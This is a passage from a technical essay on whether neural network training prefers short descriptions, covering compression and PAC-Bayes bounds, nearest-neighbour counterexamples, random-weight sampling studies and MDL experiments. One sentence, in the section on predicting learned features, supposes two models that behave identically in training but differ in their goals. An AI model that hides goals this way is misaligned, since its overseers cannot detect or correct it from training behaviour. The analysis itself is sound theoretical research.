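A learner that minimises training error plus this penalty trades some fit for simplicity. Sterkenburg argues that this is a good strategy even for someone who doesn't believe the world is simple. Suppose there are 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100 and equal weights. If the best hypothesis is in the 25th class, the error term in the guarantee falls by almost half compared with searching the largest class directly. If the best hypothesis is only in the 100th, the error term rises by about 2 per cent. The learner can also see afterwards which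 class its hypothesis came from, which gives some indication of whether favouring simplicity helped.

The compression bound is the special case in which each hypothesis is a class of its own. All these classes have the same capacity, so they differ only in the weights the researcher assigns them. Sterkenburg quotes the textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, who conclude from this case that there is "no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses". The part of Sterkenburg's defence that relies on capacity therefore doesn't apply to short descriptions of individual networks.

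The betting argument does apply. A file format can use its first bit to show whether the rest of the file is compressed or raw. If a network compresses to 8,000 bits, the researcher gets a useful guarantee, and if it doesn't compress, the file is only one bit longer than the raw version. This gives the researcher a strong reason to look for short descriptions, whether or not SGD favors them.

### What a tight bound is evidence for

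If the code is fixed before the data are seen, a network that fits the data and compresses to a short file needs an explanation, because files that short can reproduce only a tiny fraction of possible labellings. A code designed after seeing the data could encode the trained network in one bit, so its length under that code would be uninformative.

A non-vacuous bound is therefore strong evidence that the data have structure and that the architecture and the code suit that structure. Lotfi and colleagues' results fit this, since shuffling the pixels of an image removed the convolutional network's advantage. Keinath-Esmail and Louis make a related point using the no-free-lunch theorem. Every learner does no better than guessing when averaged over all possible target functions, so a preference for simplicity can help only when the data are simple. They think the key question for AI is why the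 data people care about are so simple.

The bound can't show whether training prefers short networks, because its formula includes neither how common they are among the networks that fit the data nor how often training finds them. Suppose that one in a thousand of the weight settings that fit the images compresses to 8,000 bits. If SGD returned such a setting in one run out of a thousand, it would have no preference for them, and if it did so in every run, it would strongly prefer them. A researcher who had one of these networks would compute the same limit of 23.6 per cent in both cases.

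If the researcher had taken the network from a single ordinary run, without searching for a compressible one, its short description would be evidence that SGD prefers short networks. In this example, a short network is a thousand times more likely if SGD always returns short networks than if it is indifferent to length. But that evidence would come from how the researcher obtained the network, and the bound doesn't depend on that. The evidence also wouldn't show that the preference doubles with every bit saved, as the selection claim roughly requires.

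### A learner that generalizes without a simplicity prior

If Hubinger's principle is right that a learner generalizes exactly to the extent that it approximates a simplicity prior, this separate evidence is unnecessary. We can test the principle on a much simpler learner, nearest neighbour, which stores all its training examples and gives each new input the answer of the closest stored example. It never compares the lengths of two hypotheses.

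Suppose the learner has to learn a curve over the interval from 0 to 1, with values in the same range and a slope never steeper than 1. It stores 1,000 points at random positions. A new point is on average about 0.0005 from the nearest stored one, so the learner generalizes extremely well, with an average error of at most about 0.0005.

The learned function is a staircase with 1,000 steps, whose edges depend on where the training points fell. If each position has 32 random bits, a typical staircase takes about 23,000 bits to describe exactly, even without recording the order of the points. The true curve might be a straight diagonal line that takes a few dozen bits to describe, in which case the learner's hypothesis is hundreds of times longer than necessary. The compression bound is vacuous because its penalty is about 2.8 and the error cannot exceed 1. More examples hardly help, because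 the description grows with the data.

Kearns and Vazirani describe a learner that also stores its examples in a table but gives an arbitrary answer, such as "no", to every other input. They say one would certainly not expect it to predict anything. Its description is about as long as the nearest-neighbour learner's, so length cannot explain why one generalizes and the other doesn't. The difference is that the nearest-neighbour learner assumes that similar inputs have similar answers.

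This assumption is a preference for simplicity in the sense of smoothness, but Hubinger's principle needs a simplicity prior that ranks hypotheses by description length. A defender of the principle could cite the fact that the training answers compress well, but that doesn't show that the learner weights hypotheses by their length. Alice could send the answers to Bob one at a time, using the nearest-neighbour prediction to shorten each message, and the same method works with any learner that predicts well, whichever hypotheses it favours. Good generalization implies that the answers have a short code once Bob has the inputs, which is a fact about the data.

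The nearest-neighbour method also needs suitable data. Sterkenburg notes that a version using several neighbours approaches the lowest possible error for any data distribution as examples accumulate, but that convergence can be arbitrarily slow. In the example, 1,000 points are enough because the curve is smooth.

The counterexample refutes the general principle, but neural networks in particular could still have a simplicity prior. Keinath-Esmail and Louis think they do, and describe it as a soft bias that exponentially favours functions of low Kolmogorov complexity. They base this on work by Chris Mingard, Louis and others on how networks learn Boolean functions, not on the Occam theorem.

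## Whether the bounds describe networks as they are ordinarily trained

A compression bound applies to the compressed network, which researchers produce by training a network in a special way or rounding its weights. The compressed network can behave quite differently from the one an engineer would have trained, so a tight bound for it may not explain why the ordinary network generalizes. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) write in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that it remains unclear, after much investigation, whether such explanations apply to practical networks.

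The CIFAR-10 classifier that Lotfi and colleagues trained in a subspace gets roughly a third of its own training images wrong, and these mistakes account for more than half of its certified error. An ordinary network can fit nearly all of its training images. Such a network would disagree with the compressed classifier on about a third of them, so the classifier's guarantee doesn't carry over to it.

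### An audit of the tightest image bounds

Zhang and Louis recomputed this bound for training sets of different sizes and looked at its two parts separately. The compressed network's training error was large and rose with the number of images until it was close to the test error. The complexity term, which is essentially the length of the file, stayed almost flat. Both results held on MNIST and CIFAR-10, including when the CIFAR-10 subspace had 10,000 dimensions instead of 3,500.

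The compressed network's training error rises as it gets more images, whereas an ordinary network's training error stays near zero while its test error falls. The puzzle is why ordinary networks generalize when they could memorise their data. The compressed network has only a few thousand adjustable numbers, so it can fit a small set of images but not 50,000. The gap between its training and test error closes because its training error rises, which means it avoids overfitting largely by underfitting. Classical theory already explains why a model with far fewer adjustable numbers than data points can't overfit much. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that theory can guarantee that a learner won't overfit or that it won't underfit, but not both.

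The measured complexity stays nearly flat as the training set grows. If networks generalized because training found simple descriptions of the data, one would expect it to depend on how much there was to learn. The bound improves with more data almost entirely because the square-root formula divides the file length by the number of images. A file of 10,024 bits adds about 83 percentage points to the certified error with 5,000 images and about 26 with 50,000, and any other file of that length would give the same improvement. Zhang and Louis conclude that a numerically tight bound need not be a correct causal explanation, and that this one arguably measures the quality of the compression scheme.

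Defenders of the bounds can fairly answer the point about flatness by noting that the bound as a whole responds to the data. The file holds d coarsely rounded numbers, so its length can hardly change once the researcher has fixed d. The difficulty of the task instead affects the training error or the value of d that gives the best bound. When Lotfi and colleagues let d vary, the best value was ten times as large for CIFAR-100 as for MNIST, and no value worked for shuffled labels.

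The difference in training error is harder to explain away. A defender can argue that it is striking for such small random subspaces to contain a fairly good convolutional classifier of photographs, and that ordinary training may exploit this, but the bound doesn't test whether it does. The objection is weaker for the GPT-2 models, because OpenAI trained them in the usual way and Lotfi and colleagues only rounded their weights afterwards. But the length of the resulting file is close to the number of weights times the bits per weight, so it would be nearly the same for a GPT-2 trained on noise and rounded equally coarsely.

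### A bound on functions instead of weights

The audit is part of a wider criticism of measures computed from a network's final weights. Zhang and Louis changed one training setting at a time, in ways that barely affected test error, and tracked how the measures changed. One measure, the path norm, combines the sizes of the weights along every route from input to output. For a 50-layer network on FashionMNIST, it was about 100,000 with one optimiser and about 0.1 with another at the same learning rate. A standard PAC-Bayes measure was less erratic, but its values were nearly identical for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the networks' test errors differed clearly.

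They also proved that in networks with certain normalisation layers, changing the training schedule can make the weights grow enormously while the network computes exactly the same function at every step as it would have under the original schedule. Measures based on the size of the weights then rise by orders of magnitude, even though the network generalizes exactly as well as before.

Their alternative, which Guillermo Valle-Pérez and Louis introduced in 2020, avoids the final weights altogether. Draw a network's weights at random, without any training, and let P(S) be the probability that the resulting function gives the correct label to every example in the training set S. For two classes and n examples, the bound on the error ε is

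−ln(1 − ε) < (ln 1/P(S) + ln n + ln 1/δ + ln 1/γ)/(n − 1).

The bound applies to a function drawn at random from those that fit the training data, in proportion to their prior probability. The risk that it fails is δ for the choice of training set and γ for the draw of the function.

Suppose there are 10,000 training images and random weights fit them all with probability e^(−2000), or about one in 10^869. With δ and γ both at 0.05, the bound on the error is about 18 per cent. If the labels are coin flips, a typical labelling has a probability of at most about 2^(−10,000), because the probabilities of all 2^10,000 possible labellings sum to one. The bound then rises to 50 per cent, the error rate of random guessing.

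This is still a description-length argument. A probability of e^(−2000) corresponds to a message of about 2,900 bits, compared with 10,000 bits for sending the labels one by one. But the code comes from the architecture's distribution over functions, so the argument doesn't require compressing a trained network.

These probabilities are too small to estimate by sampling networks, so the researchers approximate them with a Gaussian process, a statistical model of the functions that extremely wide networks compute when their weights are random. The resulting bound ranks MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly by difficulty. It rises smoothly as more labels are wrong, and it falls with more data at about the same rate as the test error.

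Zhang and Louis also rearranged the pixels of MNIST images. Using the same rearrangement for every image leaves the task unchanged for a fully connected network but removes the local patterns that a convolutional network relies on. Using a different random rearrangement for each image destroys the usable patterns for both networks. Guessing is wrong about half the time on this task.

| Network | Pixels | Test error | Function-space bound |
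|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | original | about 3% | 14.2% |
| Fully connected | same rearrangement | about 3% | 14.2% |
| Fully connected | independent rearrangements | 49–50% | 53.2% |
| ResNet-50 | original | 1.4–2.5% | 10.1% |
| ResNet-50 | same rearrangement | 4.1–6.0% | 17.0% |
| ResNet-50 | independent rearrangements | 44–46% | 50.4% |

The bound follows the test error in every row, while the convolutional network's path norm ranges from 0.016 to 3,375 depending on the optimiser and the stopping rule.

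The method has this stability because it leaves out training, so two optimisers that produce networks of different quality from the same data get the same bound. The Gaussian process also can't represent feature learning, in which a network develops new internal representations of its inputs during training. Feature learning can greatly affect how quickly performance on some tasks improves with more data. The bound therefore describes an ordinarily trained network only to the extent that training picks each function about as often as random sampling would.

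Zhang and Louis discuss three objections to their position. The first is that a good measure should react to the optimiser, because the optimiser helps determine which function the network learns. They agree, but object to measures that change a lot when the network's predictions stay the same. The second is that newer, normalised versions of the measures are more reliable. They answer that they tested such versions, which still failed. The third is that the Gaussian process is a poor model of modern networks. They concede much of this and describe their bound as a calibration tool, not an oracle.

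### How much complexity is only in the weights

Honavar, Keshri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space*, give an exact account of what a bound on weights counts unnecessarily. Two weight settings have the same behaviour if they make identical predictions on every input. Let π_Q and π_P be the distributions over behaviours that result from the distributions Q and P over weights. If the divergence between Q and P is finite, then

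KL(Q‖P) = KL(π_Q‖π_P) + average of KL(Q(·|k)‖P(·|k)),

where the average is over behaviours k drawn from π_Q. The first term is the cost of selecting a behaviour. The second is the cost of preferring some weight settings over others that produce the same behaviour, and it has no effect on the error.

The second term can be large. A layer with h hidden units has h! orderings of those units, all of which give the same function. If the prior treats all the orderings alike and Q concentrates on one, the second term is about ln(h!) nats. For 1,000 units that is about 8,500 bits, more than the 8,000-bit file in the worked example.

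Honavar and colleagues prove that the first term is the smallest divergence that any distribution with the same behaviours can achieve, and that the PAC-Bayes bound remains valid with this term alone. The inequality is the old one applied to behaviours. In the function-space bound, the divergence equals this minimum, because the distribution keeps the prior's proportions among all the weight settings that compute the same function.

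This helps the defenders of compression, because a long description of an ordinary network's weights doesn't show that its behaviour is complicated. Failing to compress such a network is therefore weak evidence against a simplicity bias. But the decomposition doesn't make the first term easy to compute, and it treats two networks as entirely different if they disagree even slightly on a single input. The researchers also call their theory "structural rather than causal", since it doesn't show that having many equivalent weight settings improves generalization.

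### Why no bound can be tight everywhere

Experiments so far give little reason to expect that a better formula would work for every network and dataset. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks and found surprising failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures and found that each always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one experimental setting.

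Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every data distribution. They proved that when a class of functions has a large VC dimension d and the training set has at most d/2 examples, no estimate that uses only the class, the training set and the learned function can be uniformly tight. Every such estimate is off by at least about 12.5 percentage points for some algorithm and distribution.

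The proof relies on the fact that the same function and training data can arise in very different ways. Suppose there are 100,000 images with two possible labels, and a network that can represent every labelling has been trained to fit half of them without error. The algorithm might have a built-in preference for the function it returned, and that function might be the true labelling, so its error is zero. Or the algorithm might have picked arbitrarily among all the functions that fit, so the function is wrong on about half of the unseen images, or a quarter of all the images. An estimate based only on the function and the training data must be the same in both cases. The best compromise is 12.5 per cent, which is wrong by 12.5 points either way. This kind of failure affects about half of the combinations of algorithm and labelling that the theorem considers.

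Including the algorithm in the bound makes tighter estimates possible. But if an algorithm learns one family of labellings well, and another family produces similar training sets, no estimate of its error can be reliable on both. Gastpar and colleagues work this out for linear rules with 11 possible labels. Any two of these rules disagree on ten-elevenths of all inputs, so a learner that returns one of them is either always right or wrong 91 per cent of the time. For learners with a built-in preference for some of the rules, an estimate comes within about 45 percentage points of the true error at most 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin flip between the two possible errors.

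These theorems average over all possible labellings, most of which are noise, so they don't imply that any particular bound is loose on photographs. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about which published bounds the theorems cover, but they think the theorems arguably apply to some compression bounds. They recommend that anyone proposing a bound state the data distributions for which it should be tight, or make assumptions about the algorithm that rule out the difficult cases. A compression bound implicitly makes an assumption about the data, since it can be tight only when a network that compresses to a short file fits the data.

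That assumption must be very strong for the guarantee to approach the accuracy of real networks. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) calculates what a common form of the PAC-Bayes bound requires to certify an error of 1.5 per cent from 60,000 examples. The prior, which is fixed before any data are seen, must give a total weight of more than 5.3 × 10^(−12) to predictors with a training error below 1.65 per cent. That is about the weight of a single 37-bit codeword, whereas the best compressed MNIST network took 0.4 kilobytes, or about 3,200 bits.

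A prior that already sorted the digits perfectly into ten groups, and only assigned the ten digits to those groups at random, would meet the requirement, with a weight of 2.8 × 10^(−7). A prior that sorted them perfectly into 20 groups and labelled the groups at random would fail, with a weight of 1.9 × 10^(−20). Sharper inequalities for networks with almost no training error would relax the requirement, but the example shows how heavily a very tight guarantee depends on the prior.

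### Measuring the ordinary network directly

The regret that Yang and colleagues measure, the extra bits needed because a network has to learn as it encodes the labels, comes from ordinary training runs, so the objection about special training doesn't apply. Their theorem that the expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights θ requires that

Q_θ(labels | inputs) ≥ T(labels | inputs, θ).

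The left side is the probability the trained network gives to its training labels. The right side is the probability that these were the labels, given that training ended with the weights θ. Yang and colleagues expect the condition to hold when many labellings would have led to the same weights. It fails for networks that underfit, and for networks that memorise so strongly that the labels can be inferred from their weights. Nobody can check it directly for a deep network. Three of their CIFAR-100 networks fitted less than a quarter of their training data and had a negative regret, which can't be an upper limit on any description length.

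The theorem measures description length with a code matched to the weights that training tends to produce from the given inputs, which can make the result uninformative. If every image has exactly one correct label and training involves no randomness, the inputs determine the labels and therefore the weights, so the description length is zero bits however complicated the network is. The condition would also require the network to give its training labels a probability of exactly 1.

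Yang and colleagues then derive a guarantee on test error. It applies to a fixed pool of m + n labelled examples, split at random into m for training and n for testing, and they leave the extension to new data as an open problem. Their code has to specify both the weights and which examples were in the training set. With 50,000 examples in each half, specifying the training examples alone takes about 100,000 bits.

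That penalty makes the guarantee empty, because the bound allows every test answer to be wrong. If a network is right on every training example and wrong on every test example, a random split would separate its right and wrong answers this way with probability one divided by the number of possible splits. The theorem can rule out an outcome only if its probability is below a threshold, and that threshold is always smaller than one divided by the number of splits, even when the regret is zero. The bound also allows every test answer to be wrong when the network makes some mistakes in training.

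A second version, for randomized training procedures, has the same problem. With equal halves and no training errors, its upper bound on the error over the whole pool is never below 75 per cent, although that error can't exceed 50 per cent anyway. The correlation between regret and the generalization gap is still a real finding about ordinarily trained networks, but these theorems don't turn it into a guarantee.

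## Direct evidence on whether training selects short descriptions

A tight compression bound can hold even if the training method doesn't favor networks with short descriptions. To test whether it does, researchers have to look at which networks training returns out of the many that would fit the same data. This is easiest with very small networks, because researchers can write down everything such a network does.

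### Drawing networks at random

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give one yes-or-no answer. The seven inputs can be combined in 2^7 = 128 ways, so a list of 128 answers fully describes what a network does. There are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such lists, and a network with two hidden layers of 40 units can produce almost all of them. The researchers drew the weights at random up to ten billion times, without any training, and counted how often each list came up.

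A few functions came up again and again in the ten billion draws. If every function were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. The r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(89r), which is about 1 per cent for the most common one. If the same formula holds down to the rarest functions, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

To find out whether the common functions were simple, the researchers needed a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. They treated each function as a string of 128 bits and used a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, the method behind many file compressors. It reads the string from one end to the other and counts the new patterns it meets. A string of 128 zeros gets a very low score, and a string of coin flips usually gets a high one. Every high-probability function had a low score, and the probabilities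 stayed under a limit that falls exponentially with complexity:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here K(f) is the Lempel–Ziv score, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on the function. A function's probability also correlated with the size of the smallest logical expression for it, and with two measures of how easily its output changes when its inputs change.

The formula only sets an upper limit on how often a network produces a function, so a function with a short description can still be very rare. Parity, for example, answers "yes" if an odd number of inputs are "yes". It takes one line of code, but its answer changes whenever any single input changes. The limit would allow a network to produce parity often or almost never.

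### Whether the limit is trivial

The limit resembles Leonid Levin's coding theorem from the 1970s, which applies to almost any random process with a short description. Suppose such a process produces f with probability p. Anyone with a description of the process can list its possible outputs from most to least probable. At most 1/p outputs can have probability p or more, so f's position in the list takes only about log₂(1/p) bits to specify. The description of the process and this position together identify f, so a frequent output always has a short description.

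This makes the limit close to trivial. A process that picks uniformly among all 2^128 functions also satisfies it, since each function has a probability of 2^(−128) and none takes much more than 128 bits to describe. That process has no preference for simple functions, and a learner that worked that way could not generalize. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the argument doesn't prove that networks are biased, only that any bias they have will satisfy the limit.

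The theorem also requires the process's description to be much shorter than the output's. In an ordinary programming language, a program that builds a network, draws its weights and evaluates it would probably take hundreds of bits, while the functions themselves take at most about 128 bits. We can therefore conclude very little from the theorem alone about networks this small.

But the evidence comes from the measurements. The theorem allows a flat distribution, while the measured one is extremely uneven. The Lempel–Ziv score also doesn't depend on the network, so the frequent functions could have scored as complex, but they didn't.

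### Weakening the bias

An uneven distribution doesn't show that the preference for simple functions makes networks generalize. To test whether it does, Mingard, Rees and colleagues varied the strength of the preference in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). They used ten-layer networks with the same seven inputs and an S-shaped activation function, tanh. They drew the starting weights from a normal distribution whose standard deviation, σ_w, they varied between 1 and 8. A large σ_w puts such a network in what physicists call a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer and the preference for simple functions is weaker.

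The researchers trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no mistakes, then tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks among them uniformly does no better than chance on the test inputs. Networks with σ_w = 1 did much better than networks with σ_w = 8 when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. In 1,000 runs per target, the function that the σ_w = 1 network learned most often was usually simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 network tended to learn more complex ones.

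The σ_w = 8 network was still strongly biased toward simple functions by most standards. Its simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. This was not enough because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If the probability of each function halves with each bit, the two effects cancel, and the network is about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity. Mingard and colleagues found roughly this for σ_w = 1.

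Suppose the preference were slightly weaker, so that each additional bit divided the probability by 2^0.9 instead of 2. A function of 20 bits would still be about 10^27 times as likely as any one function of 120 bits. But there are 2^100 times as many functions of 120 bits, so together they would be about a thousand times as likely as the functions of 20 bits, and the learner would usually overfit.

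This is the best support so far for the exponential form of the selection claim. In these networks, a function's probability roughly halves with each extra bit of complexity, and networks with a weaker preference for simple functions generalize worse. The researchers also used the untrained networks to predict how complex the functions found by training would be. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the probability that random weights produce a function at that level by the estimated chance that such a function fits the training set. The predictions closely matched the range of complexities that SGD produced.

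However, a higher σ_w also makes the functions less smooth, because the network amplifies small differences between inputs. The experiment therefore weakens both a preference for smooth functions and a preference for short descriptions, so it can't show which was responsible for the good generalization.

### How closely SGD matches random sampling

The main evidence for larger networks is *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), which Hubinger cited as a sign that the path of training matters little. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even digits from odd ones, using 10,000 MNIST images. They did this a million times from different random weights and recorded how each trained network labelled the same 100 test images, which can be labelled in about 10^30 ways.

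They compared these frequencies with the probability that random weights that fit the training data would give each labelling. Such weights are far too rare to find by trial and error, so they used the Gaussian process approximation, as Zhang and Louis later did for their function-space bound. SGD and random sampling agreed closely. The same few tens of labellings made up 90 per cent of the results for both, and the two probabilities for the common labellings usually differed by less than a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88 per cent with SGD and 1.61 per cent with random sampling.

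The researchers found similar correlations for other variants of SGD, for convolutional networks trained on pictures of clothing, and for a network that classified film reviews. They conclude that most of the networks' inductive bias is present before training starts and doesn't come from SGD.

The figure of 10^30 makes the agreement look more striking than it is. Both methods are accurate, so both mostly produce labellings with three mistakes or fewer, and there are only about 167,000 of those. Mingard and colleagues also found that mistakes on different images were nearly independent. The probability of a labelling is then roughly the product of a separate probability for each image, so much of the agreement may arise because both methods tend to mislabel the same images.

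A factor of ten corresponds to about 3.3 bits. That is precise enough to explain why networks don't overfit, since the probabilities vary over tens or hundreds of orders of magnitude. But it is too coarse to show that training would reliably pick the simpler of two functions whose descriptions differ by a bit or two. The method also counts two networks as the same function whenever they give the same 100 answers, however much they differ elsewhere.

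### Short functions and smooth functions

For images, the researchers used the critical sample ratio instead of the Lempel–Ziv score. This ratio is the share of inputs with a nearby input that the network classifies differently. Valle Pérez and colleagues used it for a convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and both later studies used it for MNIST. In every case, random weights were more likely to produce functions with a low ratio than functions with a high one.

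A low ratio means the function is smooth, which doesn't guarantee a short description. Valle Pérez and colleagues report that their complexity measures correlate on the Boolean functions but differ in which regularities they detect. The researchers consider it an open question which measure best captures the regularity of real data. The direct evidence on description length therefore comes mainly from 128-bit strings, and the evidence from image classifiers is about smoothness.

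In 2023 Micah Goldblum and colleagues, whose experiments Wilson cites for a bias towards low Kolmogorov complexity, reported that both pretrained language models and models with random weights were more likely to generate low-complexity sequences than high-complexity ones. This was early evidence that the bias extends to the architecture behind modern AI systems. But the result concerns the texts a given network generates, whereas the selection claim is about which network training produces, and a network can be biased towards repetitive text even if its weights take billions of bits to write down.

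Some researchers later took this result as grounds for modelling training as compression, and tested the predictions of that model. But Mingard and colleagues think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 likely comes from biases that the optimiser introduces, beyond the simplicity bias that exists before training. If so, sampling random weights would miss much of what matters in the largest models.

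### Predicting which features a network learns

One test of the compression model is whether it can predict what a network will learn. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, start from the MDL rule. A model p that takes L(p) bits to describe, and needs c(p) bits on average to encode each label, has a total cost for N training examples of

L(p) + N·c(p).

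With few examples the first term dominates, so a learner that minimises the total should choose a simple model even if it predicts poorly. As N grows, it should switch to a more complex model that predicts better. The switch from model 1 to a more complex model 2 should come at

N = (L(p₂) − L(p₁)) / (c(p₁) − c(p₂)).

If recognising shapes takes 2,000 more bits than recognising colours but saves half a bit per label, the learner should switch from colours to shapes at 4,000 examples.

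The researchers trained networks on altered MNIST images to say whether a digit was smaller or greater than 5. Each image contained up to three clues. The digit's shape was the real clue, and its colour was easy to use but unreliable. A small watermark in the last column of pixels could be highly predictive, but only for a network that had memorised many arbitrary patterns. The researchers varied the size of the training dataset and tested which clue each network relied on by shuffling the clues one at a time and measuring the loss of accuracy.

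The networks switched from using colour to using shape, and in other experiments from shape to watermarks, at about the dataset sizes the formula predicted. When the researchers made colour less reliable, the networks stopped using it with less data, and when they added more watermark patterns, the networks needed more data to start using them. Across all variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the switches were gradual, while the theory predicts sudden ones.

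How much this supports the selection claim depends on how the researchers measured L(p). They trained networks on images in which only one clue was informative and computed essentially the same regret that Yang and colleagues measured. By this measure, a feature is simple if the network can learn it from few examples. The experiment therefore shows that learning curves for single features predict which feature a network uses when several are informative. This is a real success, since the prediction could have failed. But the code behind this measure depends on the network and its training method, and the result doesn't show that a feature with a short program is easy to learn.

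With trillions of training tokens, the formula gives even a tiny advantage in prediction more weight than a large difference in description length. But if two models predict the training data equally well, the formula favors the one with the smaller L(p), however much data there is. This would be the case for two models that behave identically in training and differ only in their goals.

### Small weights and short programs

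A recent theorem connects training to Kolmogorov complexity itself. Developers commonly use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that for a certain type of network, the smallest weights that can compute a function f satisfy

(sum of |weight|^p) / δ^p ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f).

K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, δ is the smallest non-zero size a weight can have, and p is 2 for ordinary weight decay. The symbol ~ means the ratio of the two sides approaches one as K(f) grows without limit.

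The proof converts between networks and programs. At fixed precision, each weight's value holds only a few bits, so most of a long program has to be stored in which weights are non-zero. A network with n non-zero weights takes about n log₂ n bits to describe, because locating each of them takes about log₂ n bits. Any network with small weights can therefore be turned into a short program. Conversely, one can store a program in the pattern of zeros and non-zeros in a large grid of weights, and add a small circuit that reads the pattern and runs the program.

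For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 weights of the smallest size. The two sides converge slowly, though. At that length, the grid in Musat's construction has about 376,000 non-zero weights, more than seven times as many. At a billion bits, it has 97 million, compared with 33 million from the formula. Even if the two sides were within 1 per cent of each other at a million bits, the uncertainty would be about 10,000 bits. We therefore can't use the theorem to determine which of two functions needs smaller weights if their complexities differ by 20 bits.

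The theorem covers only looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly and have a memory that can grow without limit. Musat also proves that minimising the training loss plus a weight penalty compresses the data almost optimally, but only if the strength of the penalty suits the task and training finds the best possible solution. The paper doesn't analyse whether SGD gets close to that solution.

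Musat also asks whether drawing the weights of a looped network at random would reproduce the Solomonoff prior, and the partial results are negative. Suppose each weight is drawn independently and the network keeps growing. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, networks with small total weight almost never occur. If it stays finite, almost no network ever produces output. Whether the first case leads to a sensible prior over programs is still open. So the best evidence for an exponential preference comes from small networks without loops. The theorem about programs of any length applies to looped networks, and nobody has shown such a preference in those.

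Developers could also build a preference for short descriptions into the training objective. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that for transformers, the architecture behind language models, there are description-length objectives whose minimum compresses any dataset optimally, up to an additive constant, as computing resources grow. It also notes that such objectives may be hard to optimise. The result concerns what developers could aim for, since ordinary training uses a different objective.

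### Volume instead of program length

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory offers a rival account of what training prefers. It measures complexity by the learning coefficient, λ, which depends on how many weight settings work almost as well as the best one. Let V(ε) be the volume of the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, so a solution with a small λ occupies a lot of space. If the loss rises with the square of any change to d weights, λ is d/2, and any further weights that have no effect on the loss add nothing to λ.

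The theory describes Bayesian learning, which gives each weight setting a probability according to how well it fits n data points. A solution's complexity then lowers its log probability by about λ ln n. With a million data points, a solution whose λ is 0.5 larger is about a thousand times less likely than an equally accurate one.

The learning coefficient λ can differ between programs of the same length. Suppose a computer has a small probability w of misreading a certain instruction, and the loss is the square of the program's error rate. If a single misreading spoils the answer, the loss grows as w², and the instruction adds 1/2 to λ. If the computer reads the instruction several times and the answer is wrong only after two misreadings, the loss grows as w⁴, and the instruction adds 1/4. By this measure, a program of 150 error-tolerant instructions would be simpler than a program of 100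 instructions without that tolerance, because the first total is 37.5 and the second is 50.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, show how this theory relates to MDL. They prove that there is a two-part code, with one part for the model and one for the data, whose total length exceeds the shortest possible average by about λ log n. The proof assumes independent data from a source that the network can represent exactly, and n has to be large. In this code, the length of a description is

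log(total volume of weight settings / volume of settings that give nearly the same predictions).

The learning coefficient is therefore a description length, but in a code determined by the architecture. A function has a short code if it occupies a large volume of weight space, whether or not it has a short program. The random-weight experiments measure much the same thing, since a function's probability is the share of weight space it occupies. If training tends to find large volumes, it favours short descriptions in this code. Connecting this to the Solomonoff prior still requires showing that functions with large volumes have short programs, and the evidence for that comes mostly from the Boolean functions.

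Urdshals and colleagues also estimated λ for the Pythia language models, up to 6.9 billion parameters, at many checkpoints during training. They rounded each checkpoint's weights more and more coarsely until its loss had risen by a fixed amount. The number of levels the weights needed rose almost linearly with the estimated λ (R² = 0.98), although the fits left out some checkpoints. The researchers warn that the λ estimates are sensitive to the method's settings and probably differ from the true values.

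Both λ and the precision the weights needed increased during pretraining, which means the models became more complex, as expected while they were still learning information from the text. The study compares versions of a model that fit the data to different degrees, so it supports λ as a measure of compressibility but doesn't test whether training selects the simpler of two models that fit equally well.

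### Short solutions that training abandons

A different kind of experiment starts with a perfect short solution and checks whether training keeps it. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well et al., 2025) did this with formal languages, sets of strings that follow exact rules. In one language, every string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Another is a tiny fragment of English with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep". For each language, the starting network was small and assigned exactly the right probability to each possible next symbol.

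They then continued to optimise these networks under four objectives. One was the MDL objective, which encodes each weight as a fraction, so that 1/10 has a short code and 1,117/50,000 has a long one. The other three were prediction error alone, prediction error plus the standard L1 penalty on the weights' absolute values, and prediction error plus the standard L2 penalty on their squares, as in ordinary weight decay. The MDL objective has no usable gradient, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the best. The table gives the results for the two languages.

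| Language | Objective | Network (bits) | Training data (bits) | Test loss above the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's then b's | perfect network at the start | 139 | 1,532 | 0% |
| | MDL | 139 | 1,529 | 0.1% |
| | L1 | 460 | 1,498 | 0.2% |
| | L2 | 600 | 1,515 | 11.4% |
| | error only | 430 | 1,488 | 13.0% |
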